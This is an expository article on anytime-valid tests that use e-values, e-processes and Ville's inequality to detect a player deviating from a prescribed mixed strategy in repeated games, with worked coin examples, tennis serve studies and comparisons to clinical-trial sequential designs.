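# Anytime-valid tests for detecting deviations from a mixed strategy

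## Why a mixed strategy can only be checked statistically

Anytime-valid tests for deviations from a mixed strategy are statistical procedures for checking whether a player who should randomise in fixed proportions does so, a problem that comes from game theory. An observer can run the test after every round and stop at any time, and the chance of accusing an honest player stays below a level the observer chose at the outset. The tests use running measures of evidence called e-processes.

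### Actions, mixed strategies and repeated games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, two players each turn a penny to heads or tails and reveal it at the same moment. The player called Even takes both coins if they match, and the player called Odd takes both if they differ. A player who always shows heads, or follows any other predictable pattern, will lose to an opponent who notices. Players can avoid this by tossing the penny, so that it shows heads with probability 1/2. When both do so, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Such a combination of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, and matching pennies has no other.

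A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, from which the player draws one action each round. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross one of three bridges while a pursuer lies in wait at one of them. If the fugitive rolls a die to choose the bridge, the probability of escape is 2/3 wherever the pursuer stands, but the pursuer might discover and exploit any habit in the choice.

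In a *repeated game* the same players meet in the same game round after round. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, give a standard model of this. Each round, every player picks a mixed strategy, chance draws an action from it, and everyone then sees the actions. Nobody sees the mixed strategies. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a payoff t rounds in the future counts for βᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor β is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the players' patience. A player's total is

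(1 − β) · (u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + …),

where uₜ is the expected payoff in round t. The factor 1 − β turns the sum into a weighted average, so a player who earns 0.1 more in every round earns 0.1 more overall.

In matching pennies, neither player has much reason to cheat. If Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability, Even gains nothing by favouring heads. In a repeated game, however, players can agree on mixed strategies that would not be equilibria of a single round and back the agreement with a threat of punishment. One action may then have a higher payoff than the other, which tempts the player to choose it slightly too often. For example, an inspector who should choose between two sites each morning by tossing a fair coin may be tempted to favour the one much nearer home. Similarly, in the running example, a player should play heads and tails with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 (the prescribed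 strategy, p) but in fact plays them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 (the actual strategy, q).

### What a single action can prove

The *support* of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. A single action outside the support proves a deviation, because an honest player would never take it. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player has agreed to mix rock and paper evenly, playing scissors even once proves that the player deviated.

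An action inside the support cannot prove a deviation. In the running example, heads is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely under q as under p, and tails is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. Longer records are stronger evidence but never become conclusive. Ten heads in a row are about six times as likely from the deviator as from the honest player, yet the honest player will still produce them on average once in every 1,024 sets of ten rounds. Every other particular sequence of ten is equally rare under honest play, so rarity alone does not show that a player deviated, and the observer has to decide in advance which records will count as suspicious.

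Work on computing equilibria has mostly avoided this difficulty. *Making the Best of Limited Memory in Multi-Player Discounted Sum Games* (2014) concentrates on pure strategies because observers ordinarily see which action a player took but not why. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) treats deviations inside the support as undetectable. Its algorithm chooses future payoffs that leave each player (approximately) indifferent between the actions in the support, which removes the motive to deviate and so the need for detection. Such deviations are undetectable only if detection requires certainty, since a player's actions can still provide statistical evidence of them.

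Sometimes the observer can look inside the randomising device. *K-Implementation* (2011) describes a setting where an interested party can view a user's algorithm, including its coin flips. A mixed strategy is then as easy to check as a pure one. Human players and most firms cannot be inspected this way.

If play never ended, the actions alone would be enough to reveal a wrong proportion. In *Identifying the Deviator*, Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022) imagine Alice and Bob reporting coin tosses to an observer who sees only the reports. If both toss fair coins, each one's share of heads converges to 1/2 with probability 1, so a share that converges to 0.6 shows that the player deviated. But convergence is a property of the whole infinite sequence, and a fair coin could have produced any finite sequence of reports.

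Capitaine and colleagues give two examples from outside game theory of people judging conduct from accumulating, noisy data. Under the standards of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, auditors form numerical expectations of a firm's accounts and investigate results that deviate statistically from them. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Athlete Biological Passport tracks blood and other markers over time, and athletes face sanctions when their record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

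### The testing problem

In statistical terms, the observer must choose between two claims. The *null hypothesis* is that the player draws every action from p, independently of everything that came before. The *alternative* is that the player follows some other rule, which could be a different fixed mixture, a mixture that drifts, or a rule that reacts to past play. The null hypothesis requires independence because a player who strictly alternates heads and tails matches the proportions of a fair coin, but each action can be predicted from the last.

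The null hypothesis determines the probability of every possible record, which is the product of the probabilities p assigns to its actions. The alternative leaves these probabilities almost entirely unspecified, because the observer does not know q, or even whether there is a single q.

A *Type I error* is rejecting the null when it is true, which here means accusing an honest player. A *Type II error* is failing to reject the null when the player deviates. The *significance level* α is the observer's upper limit on the probability of a Type I error, often 0.05. The *power* of a test against a given deviation is the probability of detecting it, or 1 minus the probability of a Type II error. Because the null is so specific, the observer can guarantee that the probability of a Type I error is at most α, but power depends on how the player deviates.

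Suppose the observer watches 100 rounds and accuses the player if heads comes up 60 times or more. An honest player, who plays heads with probability 0.5, has about a 2.8% chance of being falsely accused. A deviator who plays heads with probability 0.6 is caught about 54% of the time, which is the test's power. Raising the threshold to 65 heads cuts the false accusation rate to about 0.2%, but the power falls to about 18%. With the number of rounds fixed, the observer can make fewer false accusations only by missing more deviators.

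Fixing the number of rounds is itself a choice. Someone who watches a game as it unfolds would rather stop once the evidence is good enough, and the idea that makes this precise is the *stopping time*: a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. "Stop when heads first leads tails by ten" is a stopping time. "Stop just before the next tails" is not, because following it takes knowledge of the future. Capitaine and colleagues define the rejection time τ of a test as the first round at which it rejects the null, with τ = ∞ if it never does. If monitoring has no set end, the requirement on Type I error becomes

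P(τ < ∞) ≤ α when the player is honest,

which is a much stronger demand than a 5% chance of error at one scheduled check. On the other side, the observer wants τ to be finite, and preferably small on average, when the player deviates.

### Two measures of how far a player has strayed

How much harm a deviation can do and how quickly a test can detect it depend on different measures of the gap between p and q.

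The *total variation distance*, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of actions. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over single actions:

ε = ½ · Σₐ |q(a) − p(a)|.

In the running example this is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, because the deviator has moved a tenth of the total probability from tails to heads. One can think of the deviator as playing as an honest player would in nine rounds out of ten, on average, and switching from tails to heads in the other. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a switch can gain at most 1, so the deviation gains at most 0.1 per round on average. It gains less if the payoff from heads is only slightly higher than the payoff from tails.

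The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how fast the evidence builds. Each observed action has a likelihood ratio q(a)/p(a), which is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails in the example. Ratios from independent rounds multiply, so their logarithms add. The KL divergence is the average amount that one round adds when the player is in fact using q:

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) · ln( q(a)/p(a) ).

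For the running example,

KL(q‖p) = 0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 = 0.1094 − 0.0893 = 0.0201.

Each heads adds 0.182 to the running total and each tails subtracts 0.223. The deviator plays heads just often enough for the total to drift upwards, while an honest player's total drifts down by 0.0204 a round. These drifts are small compared with the noise. After 100 rounds of the deviator's play, the total averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 2.0, so many deviators will still look honest at that point.

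The order of the strategies in KL(q‖p) matters because the divergence averages over the actions that the deviator actually plays. If q gives any probability to an action outside the support of p, the divergence is infinite, which fits the fact that a single such action proves a deviation. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) excludes this case from its bounds on detection time for a known mixed strategy. Detection can take time even when the divergence is infinite. If a player uses a forbidden action in 1% of rounds, an observer who checks only for forbidden actions will take about 100 rounds on average to detect the deviation.

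Two deviations with the same ε can take very different amounts of time to detect. Suppose the prescribed strategy is 0.99/0.01 and the player uses 0.89/0.11. The distance is again 0.1, so the cap on the gain is the same, but the divergence is 0.169, more than eight times that of the running example, because the player chooses the rare action eleven times as often as prescribed. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(q‖p) is at least 2ε², which is 0.02 when ε is 0.1. The running example's divergence is 0.0201, so it is about as hard to detect as a deviation of its size can be.

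### Why small deviations have to be set aside

Smaller deviations produce less evidence relative to what they can gain. Near a fair coin, the divergence is almost exactly 2ε², so halving the deviation halves the most it can gain per round but cuts the evidence per round to a quarter. As q approaches p, the evidence per round approaches zero, and the number of rounds needed to tell them apart grows without bound.

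A player who shows heads with probability 0.501 instead of 0.5 is hard to detect. Pinsker's inequality, applied to whole sequences of 1,000 rounds, shows that any test is at most 3.2 percentage points more likely to flag this player than an honest one. A test with α = 0.05 will therefore detect the deviation within 1,000 rounds with probability at most 8.2%. More rounds would help, but for any fixed number of rounds, some deviations are too small to detect reliably.

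Gauthier and colleagues meet the same obstacle when they test whether players are in equilibrium, so their alternative hypothesis requires that some player forgo a gain of at least η per round. In their example, a player repeats one action forever although another would yield η more per round. The evidence in their test is then multiplied each round by 1 + λη, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the evidence responds to each round's result. With λ = 0.5 and a rejection threshold of 20, the test needs 62 rounds to reject if η is 0.1 and 5,993 if η is 0.001. The number of rounds grows without limit as η shrinks to zero, even though nothing in this example is random.

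Capitaine and colleagues instead define the margin around the strategy, requiring detection only of deviations that lie further than ε from p in total variation distance. They prove that a player who always stays within ε can raise their discounted payoff by at most ε, so a player gains little from deviations that escape the test. (Their proof takes the sum of absolute differences to be at most ε, whereas their definition allows 2ε. The result still holds because, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the gain is at most half that sum.) The observer still has to choose ε. It must be below 0.1 to ensure that the test covers the 0.6/0.4 player, and each further reduction requires the observer to detect smaller deviations, which takes more observations.

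## Tests with a fixed number of rounds, and what repeated checking does to them

Once the observer has decided how small a deviation is worth detecting, the simplest plan is to fix the number of rounds, n, in advance, record every action, and test the record once at the end. The two parts of the null hypothesis, correct proportions and independent rounds, each have a standard test.

### Testing the proportions and the order

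The *chi-squared goodness-of-fit test* compares the number of times the player took each action, nₐ, with the number an honest player would average, n·p(a):

T = Σₐ (nₐ − n·p(a))² / (n·p(a)).

If the player is honest and n is large, T approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of actions. With two actions, T exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of honest records. If a player who should mix 0.5/0.5 plays heads 60 times in 100 rounds, T = 10²/50 + 10²/50 = 4, just above 3.84, so the test rejects at the 5% level. The chance of an honest record at least this lopsided is 4.6% under the approximation, but the exact chance is 5.7%.

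T doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so strict alternation gives a perfect fit, T = 0. The *runs test* uses only the order. A run is an unbroken string of the same action, so heads, heads, tails, heads contains three runs. If the rounds are independent, every ordering of a given number of heads and tails is equally likely, and the observer can calculate the expected number of runs. Fifty heads and fifty tails form 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Strict alternation produces 100 runs, almost ten standard deviations above that average. But a player who keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, tails produces 50 runs in 100 rounds, with exactly 50 heads, and passes both tests even though an opponent could soon predict every move.

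*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) combines the two tests, using a version of the runs test that allows more than two actions. Each test runs at level α/2, and the player fails if either one rejects. The chance that at least one test falsely rejects is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the combined error stays within α (the *Bonferroni correction*). Ganzfried applied this to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer, with equal probabilities as the null hypothesis. At α = 0.05, the combined test rejected the null hypothesis for 195 of them. Ten failed both tests, 17 failed only the frequency test, and 168 failed only the runs test, so checking only frequencies would have missed most of the non-random play.

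Ganzfried's conclusion that the other 305 people were following the uniform strategy is too strong. Someone who plays rock 43% of the time and splits the rest evenly would have only about a 17% chance of failing this frequency test after 50 rounds.

### Serves in professional tennis

Tennis players have good reason to randomise their serves, since a receiver who knows where the serve is going can return it more easily. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) used 3,026 first serves from ten matches between leading men to test whether servers won equally often when serving left and right. In equilibrium, a server who mixes the two must do so, because otherwise he would do better to favour one side. They could not compare the serves with a prescribed p, because nobody knows the payoffs in a tennis point well enough to calculate the equilibrium proportions.

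Walker and Wooders divided the serves into 40 cases by match, server and side of the court. A chi-squared test rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in one case, when chance alone would produce about two. The runs test rejected independence in five, and a joint test of independence over all 40 gave a p-value of 0.001 (the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null is true). Overall, the players switched direction too often. The good fit on win rates is limited evidence because their joint test of equal win rates could miss a sizable deviation. In a typical point in their model, the receiver should guess left two thirds of the time. If every receiver had guessed left only half the time, the test would have detected it with probability 0.58.

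*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) supports both findings for men, using a much larger dataset of ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves in 3,172 matches. Men's win rates again fitted equilibrium closely, while women's fitted less well because of matches in which the receiver ranked below the median. Both men and women switched too often, with an average correlation between successive first serves of −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. Correlations this small are hard to detect in a single match. With about 30 first serves per case, the runs test rejected independence in roughly 10% of the men's cases, compared with the 5% expected if serves were independent.

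Gauriot and colleagues also found that one of the earlier methods, a joint test built on chi-squared p-values, is unreliable in large samples. The chi-squared approximation is slightly wrong in every case, and the errors add up over thousands of cases. In simulations of 7,000 cases with 30 serves each, the joint test rejected the null every time, although it was true. They replaced it with a test based on exact probabilities. Anyone who monitors thousands of players would also need to avoid this approximation error.

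Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute the finding on win rates. They add serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction and model the whole service game instead of treating each point separately. They reject equal win probabilities for most of the elite players they study. They also argue that switching need not be a mistake, because a server's or receiver's success can depend on where the last serves went ("muscle memory"), in which case even equilibrium play would be correlated. This disagreement about what the players should do does not arise when players have agreed on p and on independent draws, because their agreement includes the null hypothesis.

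### How many rounds to plan for

In the running example, the observer suspects that a player who should mix 0.5/0.5 favours heads, so a one-sided test on the number of heads is enough. For large n this number is approximately normal. An honest player averages 0.5n heads with a standard deviation of 0.5√n, and the 0.6/0.4 deviator averages 0.6n with a standard deviation of 0.49√n. To keep false accusations at α, the observer sets the threshold at 0.5n + z·0.5√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. To catch the deviator 95% of the time, the same threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the deviator's average. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

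n = ( (0.5·z + 0.49·1.645) / 0.1 )².

This comes to about 265 rounds for α = 0.05 (z = 1.645), 388 for α = 0.01 (z = 2.326) and 553 for α = 0.001 (z = 3.090). Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 makes false accusations fifty times rarer but only about doubles the number of rounds. For the same two coins, with both error probabilities at 5%, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports 280 rounds from a numerical calculation, so the approximation is close.

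The number of rounds n depends on q, which the observer does not know. If the player plays heads with probability 0.55, the 265-round test detects the deviation only about half the time, and a test with 95% power would need about 1,077 rounds. If the probability is 0.7, about 62 rounds would be enough, so the observer waits about 200 rounds longer than necessary. The observer may therefore want to test the record as it grows and stop as soon as the result is significant.

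### What happens when the observer keeps checking

Each check is another chance to wrongly flag an honest player. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how quickly the overall chance of a false alarm grows when the observer tests at the 5% level after every observation. The table gives the paper's figures as reported in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003), except the figure for 1,000 checks, which comes from the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*.

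| Number of checks | False rejections, fair coin | False rejections, normally distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | – | 53.0% |

The coin's figures are lower because the number of heads must be a whole number. Even five heads in five tosses is not significant at 5% in a two-sided test, so the first five checks cannot reject. The coin's error rate still climbs with further checks, reaching about 26% after 150 tosses in a simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014).

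If the checking never ends, the error rate rises to 100%. Let Zₙ be the honest player's excess of heads after n rounds, measured in standard deviations, so that a two-sided 5% test rejects when Zₙ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The *law of the iterated logarithm* states that, with probability 1, Zₙ comes arbitrarily close to

√(2 · ln ln n)

infinitely often, and goes above it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. This boundary grows without limit, so it eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed threshold, and Zₙ must at some point pass the threshold too. One can see roughly why by imagining checks at 100 rounds, 10,000 rounds, 1,000,000 rounds and so on. Each record is a hundred times as long as the one before, so the earlier rounds hardly affect it, and each check is almost a fresh 5% chance of a false accusation. Over infinitely many such chances, one is certain to come up. *Hypothesis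 testing with e-values* gives the traditional name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

The boundary grows extremely slowly, from about 1.97 at 1,000 rounds to 2.29 at a million, and reaches 3 only at around 10³⁹ rounds. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who thought this made the objection "theoretical rather than practical". He was right that nobody will wait until a false rejection is certain, but the table shows that the error is already several times its nominal level after 100 checks, and an observer who checks every round of a game reaches 100 checks quickly.

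### Planning the checks in advance

Medical researchers have the same problem, since they want to stop a trial early if a treatment clearly works. Their standard solution is the *group-sequential design*, which fixes a maximum sample size and a schedule of checks, and makes each check stricter so that the total error stays at α. McPherson (1974) showed that ten checks at 5% each raise the total error to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% each time brings it back to 5% (recounted in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

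Pocock's design (1977) works this way and uses the same critical value at every check. O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end. For three evenly spaced checks and a two-sided α of 0.05, *Sequential Analysis* gives Pocock's critical value as 2.289 each time, and O'Brien and Fleming's as 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. Suppose a player should choose heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, and an observer checks after 100, 200 and 300 rounds. The player fails under Pocock's design with at least 62, 117 or 170 heads (or as many tails) at the respective checks, and under O'Brien and Fleming's with at least 68, 118 or 168. Pocock's design catches large deviations sooner but gives up more power at the final check.

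Both designs require the observer to fix the number and timing of the checks. Lan and DeMets (1983) relaxed this with *alpha spending*. The observer decides in advance how much of α to use up by each fraction of the planned data, and calculates each critical value at the time of the check. Checks can then come early or late, as long as the results so far do not influence their timing. By the final planned check the observer has used up all of α, and any later check adds to the risk of a false accusation.

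An observer who knows when monitoring will end gains power by planning for it. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that works for 45% of patients against a control that works for 30%, with up to 200 patients in each group and 20 checks. The target was a one-sided false positive rate of at most 2.5%, but unadjusted checking produced a rate of 14.8%. An O'Brien–Fleming-type design met the target and detected the effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for an e-process. The e-process's threshold has to cover every check that might come after the last patient, and its false positive rate within the trial was only 1.2%.

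Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when researchers check after every pair of patients, with the group-sequential test's power falling to 10% and the e-process's rising to 75%. This result is doubtful. The group-sequential rule produced 4.3% false positives in that simulation, so its calibration had failed, probably because the estimated variance can be zero after the first few patients, which makes the test statistic infinite. In theory, group-sequential designs still work under continuous checking if it has a known end. O'Brien and Fleming's final critical value rises only from 1.96 to about 2.24, and the power in this trial would stay near 86%.

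When the number of rounds is fixed in advance, a test can allow stopping at any time with only slightly more data. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a method that uses the data so far to predict whether the planned fixed-sample test will reject. It matches that test's power with about 2% more data, whereas earlier anytime-valid methods often needed nearly twice as much. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) recommends group-sequential designs when a protocol sets a maximum sample, and the alternative framework when monitoring may continue indefinitely.

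*Adaptive designs* let researchers change the sample size and the number of checks midway through a study in response to the data, without a rule set in advance. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the techniques behind these designs are formally equivalent to tests built from sequential e-values, so dropping the fixed number of rounds in this way amounts to anytime-valid testing.

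A repeated game often has no known last round, so if the observer announces a final check, the player can deviate freely after it. The observer could keep checking by starting a new 5% test every 300 rounds, but an honest player would then have about a 64% chance of being falsely accused at least once within 6,000 rounds. The observer needs a single threshold that an honest player has at most probability α of ever crossing. Ville's inequality gives such a threshold for e-processes.

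## E-values, e-processes and validity at any stopping time

An observer can measure the evidence against a player by betting on the player's actions at odds that would be fair if the player were honest. Nobody can expect to profit against an honest player at these odds, so an observer who turns a stake of 1 into 20 has good reason to suspect a deviation. E-values and e-processes are measures of evidence with this betting interpretation.

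### Betting against the null hypothesis

In the running example, the player should play heads with probability 0.5, and the observer suspects that heads comes up too often. A hypothetical ticket costs 1 and pays 1.2 if the next action is heads and 0.8 if it is tails. If the player is honest, the ticket pays 0.5 · 1.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 1 on average, so the price is fair. If the player instead plays heads with probability 0.6, it pays 1.04 on average.

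The payout of such a ticket is an *e-value*: the realised value of a nonnegative statistic S whose expectation under the null hypothesis is at most 1. With E₀ for the expectation under honest play and P₀ for the probability, the condition is

E₀[S] ≤ 1.

Large e-values are rare under the null. If S reached 20 with probability above 5%, those cases alone would push its average above 1. The same reasoning gives P₀(S ≥ 1/α) ≤ α for any α, which is *Markov's inequality*.

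The payouts 1.2 and 0.8 are the likelihood ratios q(a)/p(a) for heads and tails. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) shows that every fair bet against a single distribution is a likelihood ratio. This is because the payouts, each multiplied by the probability that p gives to its action, are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a mixed strategy q, which is the strategy the bettor suspects. For example, a ticket that pays 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails is a bet that the player plays heads with probability 0.75.

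Now let the observer start with 1 and put all the winnings into a new ticket each round. After t rounds the observer's wealth, Mₜ, is the product of the payouts so far. For example, 60 heads in 100 rounds bring it to 7.5. Three definitions describe how such a wealth can behave under the null:

- A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A *test martingale* is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, like the wealth of someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets.
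- A *supermartingale* is a process whose expected next value is at most its present value. The bets are fair or worse.
- An *e-process* is a nonnegative process with E₀[M_τ] ≤ 1 at every stopping time τ. No rule for when to quit gives the bettor an expected wealth above the initial stake.

Every test martingale is an e-process, and so is every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. This follows from Doob's *optional stopping theorem*, which states that no rule for when to stop can turn a fair game into a favourable one. The observer may also adapt the bet in each round to earlier actions, as in the plug-in e-process, provided each bet is fair when the observer places it.

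The theorem covers stopping times with no upper limit only because wealth can't fall below zero. Casino gamblers call it a "martingale" when they double the bet after every loss, so that the first win recovers all the losses and adds the original bet. With unlimited credit, a gambler who starts with 1 and first bets 1 is certain to finish with 2, although every bet is fair. A gambler who can't borrow may go broke before winning, and this risk cancels the advantage.

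### Ville's inequality and the test it gives

*Ville's inequality* extends Markov's inequality from one moment to the whole course of the game. For any e-process,

P₀(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some round t) ≤ α.

The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be the first round at which the evidence reaches 1/α, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Choose any round n, and let the observer stop at τ or at n, whichever comes first. This is a stopping time, which we can call σ, so

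1 ≥ E₀[M_σ] ≥ (1/α) · P₀(τ ≤ n).

The first inequality follows from the definition of an e-process. The second holds because the evidence is at least 1/α if the crossing happens by round n, and is nonnegative otherwise. Hence P₀(τ ≤ n) ≤ α for every n, and letting n → ∞ gives P₀(τ < ∞) ≤ α.

The test therefore rejects the null at the first round where the evidence reaches 1/α. The threshold is 20 for α = 0.05, 100 for α = 0.01 and 1,000 for α = 0.001. It stays the same however often the observer checks, and the observer does not need to fix a schedule or final round in advance.

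In the running example the bound is nearly exact. Each heads multiplies wealth by 1.2, so wealth is between 20 and 24 when it first crosses the threshold. Against an honest player, a bettor who never crosses eventually loses almost all their wealth. The game is fair, so average wealth up to the first crossing stays at 1, and in the long run all of it must come from bettors who cross. The probability of crossing is therefore between 1/24 and 1/20, which gives an honest player a lifetime risk of false accusation between 4.2% and 5%.

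The guarantee also holds for an observer who sees the finished record and then picks the round with the strongest evidence of deviation. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that three statements are equivalent: the chance of ever making a false rejection is at most α, the chance of making one at any stopping time is at most α, and the chance of making one at a round chosen with hindsight is at most α.

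The same equivalence fails for the amount of evidence. Suppose the observer's wealth peaked at 20 and then fell back to 5. The observer may still reject at the 5% level because the wealth reached the threshold of 20, but the e-value is now 5. The peak is not an e-value, because it is chosen with hindsight. In the running example, the expected peak against an honest player is infinite. Half the square root of the peak is a valid e-value, but here it is only 2.2.

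### Why a bound at each fixed round is not enough

By definition, an e-process has an expectation of at most 1 at every stopping time. A bound that holds only at each fixed round is easier to check but gives no protection against repeated looks.

Consider a sequence of independent draws, each worth 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The mean is exactly 1 in every round. Yet the chance that at least one of the first 100 draws is worth 20 is

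1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%,

and it approaches 100% as the draws continue. An observer who stops at the first 20 always ends with 20, so the expectation at this stopping time is 20 instead of 1.

In betting terms, this observer buys a new ticket each round with fresh money and reports only the latest payout. It takes an average of 20 tickets to win 20, so the observer makes no profit on average. To report the result honestly, the observer would have to track one initial stake. If the observer reinvests all of that stake each round, the first losing ticket wipes it out, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is exactly 5%.

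The appendix of *Test-then-Punish* makes this mistake. Capitaine and colleagues define an e-process as a nonnegative process with a mean of at most 1 at each fixed round, and they treat the term as a synonym for a test martingale. The independent draws above would meet their definition. The mistake does not affect their bound on false accusations, because they also prove that the process they use is a nonnegative martingale with mean 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

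### Null hypotheses that contain many distributions

An agreed mixed strategy gives a *simple* null hypothesis, one that contains a single distribution. A *composite* null contains several, and the observer must keep the false accusation rate below α for each of them.

A single bet is sometimes enough to test a whole range of probabilities. Suppose the observer wants to tolerate any player whose probability of heads is at most 0.55. The observer can bet on 0.6 against 0.55 with a ticket that pays 0.6/0.55 = 1.09 on heads and 0.4/0.45 = 0.89 on tails. The average payout is 1 when the player uses 0.55, and it is lower for every smaller probability (0.99 at 0.5). The wealth is therefore a supermartingale for every tolerated player, including one whose probability changes between rounds but never exceeds 0.55.

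For other composite nulls, no such bet can work. Suppose the observer doesn't know the proportions and is testing only whether the player draws independently from some fixed mixture. This is a case of testing *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the same actions is equally likely. If there are two actions, heads and tails, a bet on the next one would have to be fair or worse for every possible coin. Some coins almost always land heads and others almost always land tails, so neither outcome can pay more than 1, and the observer can never make money, whatever the player does. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves more generally that nonnegative supermartingales under this null can never increase, so tests built on them have no power.

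An e-process can still succeed. The observer plays a separate game against each distribution in the null, all on the same record, and reports the smallest wealth. If even the worst of these games has made a large profit, every distribution in the null looks implausible. With Q for a suspected pattern of play and P_θ for a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the smallest wealth is

Mₜ = Q(record) / max_θ P_θ(record).

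Mₜ is an e-process because, whichever coin θ the player uses, Mₜ is at most the wealth in the game against that coin, and that wealth has expectation at most 1 at every stopping time.

For example, let Q be a player who starts at random and then switches action with probability 0.9 each round. Ten strictly alternating actions have probability 0.5 · 0.9⁹ = 0.194 under Q. The best-fitting coin is fair and gives them probability 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. The evidence is the ratio of these probabilities, 198, which is well above the threshold of 20. This process is not a supermartingale, because its expected value can increase. It always equals 0.5 after the first round, but if the coin is fair, its average after the second round is 0.925, which is still below 1.

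The e-process in *Testing exchangeability* has the same form, but its numerator is an average over many alternatives, weighted by a standard prior. The survey by Ramdas and colleagues describes a second solution, in which the observer discards some of the information. This allows fewer stopping times and betting strategies, and a useful martingale can exist for the reduced data.

*Universal inference*, which Wasserman and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns the ratio above into a general method. The denominator is the highest likelihood that any distribution in the null gives to the data. The numerator is the product of the likelihoods of the individual observations, each computed under a distribution estimated from the earlier ones. The method works whenever the observer can compute the denominator, but it tends to be conservative.

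Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point to a better e-value, the *numeraire*, for testing a composite null against a single alternative. It is at least as large as the universal e-value for every data set, but a sequence of numeraires calculated at successive sample sizes is generally not an e-process. Neither problem arises if the player has agreed on p, because the denominator then contains only one strategy and universal inference reduces to an ordinary likelihood ratio.

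### Why efficient methods rest on martingales

Ramdas and colleagues show that every admissible method of monitoring a player is based on betting. A valid method is *admissible* if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better. For a simple null, they prove that an e-process is admissible if and only if it is a nonnegative martingale with an initial expectation of 1. For composite nulls, admissible methods must also be built from nonnegative martingales, though the e-process itself need not be one.

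Their result for tests is more demanding. For a test at level α to be admissible, it must reject when a martingale reaches exactly 1/α, and the martingale must end at 0 if the test never rejects. The likelihood-ratio test in the running example can overshoot, because wealth can jump from just below 20 to almost 24. The observer can fix this by betting only enough near the threshold to reach 20 on heads. Heads then still leads to rejection, and the observer loses less wealth on tails.

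Even a fixed-sample test can be expressed as a martingale. Suppose the observer plans to accuse the player if heads comes up at least 59 times in 100 rounds, which happens to 4.4% of honest players. After each round, the observer can calculate the probability that an honest player would reach 59 heads by round 100, given the results so far, and divide it by the initial 4.4%. This ratio is a test martingale. It reaches its maximum of 22.6 when the 59th heads comes up, and falls to 0 once 59 heads are no longer possible.

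Admissibility is little help in choosing a martingale. An observer who never bets keeps a wealth of exactly 1, which is an admissible e-process but can never detect anything. To detect deviations, the observer must choose bets that make money when the deviations that matter occur.

### How the methods developed

Jean Ville published his inequality in 1939, in work on the foundations of probability. In the 1940s Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis with a test that monitors the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Wald proved the test's error bound from scratch, although he knew of Ville's thesis. From the 1960s Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed *tests of power one*, which are certain to reject eventually if the null is false. They also developed *confidence sequences*, which give an interval at each sample size such that, with a chosen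 probability, all the intervals contain the true value.

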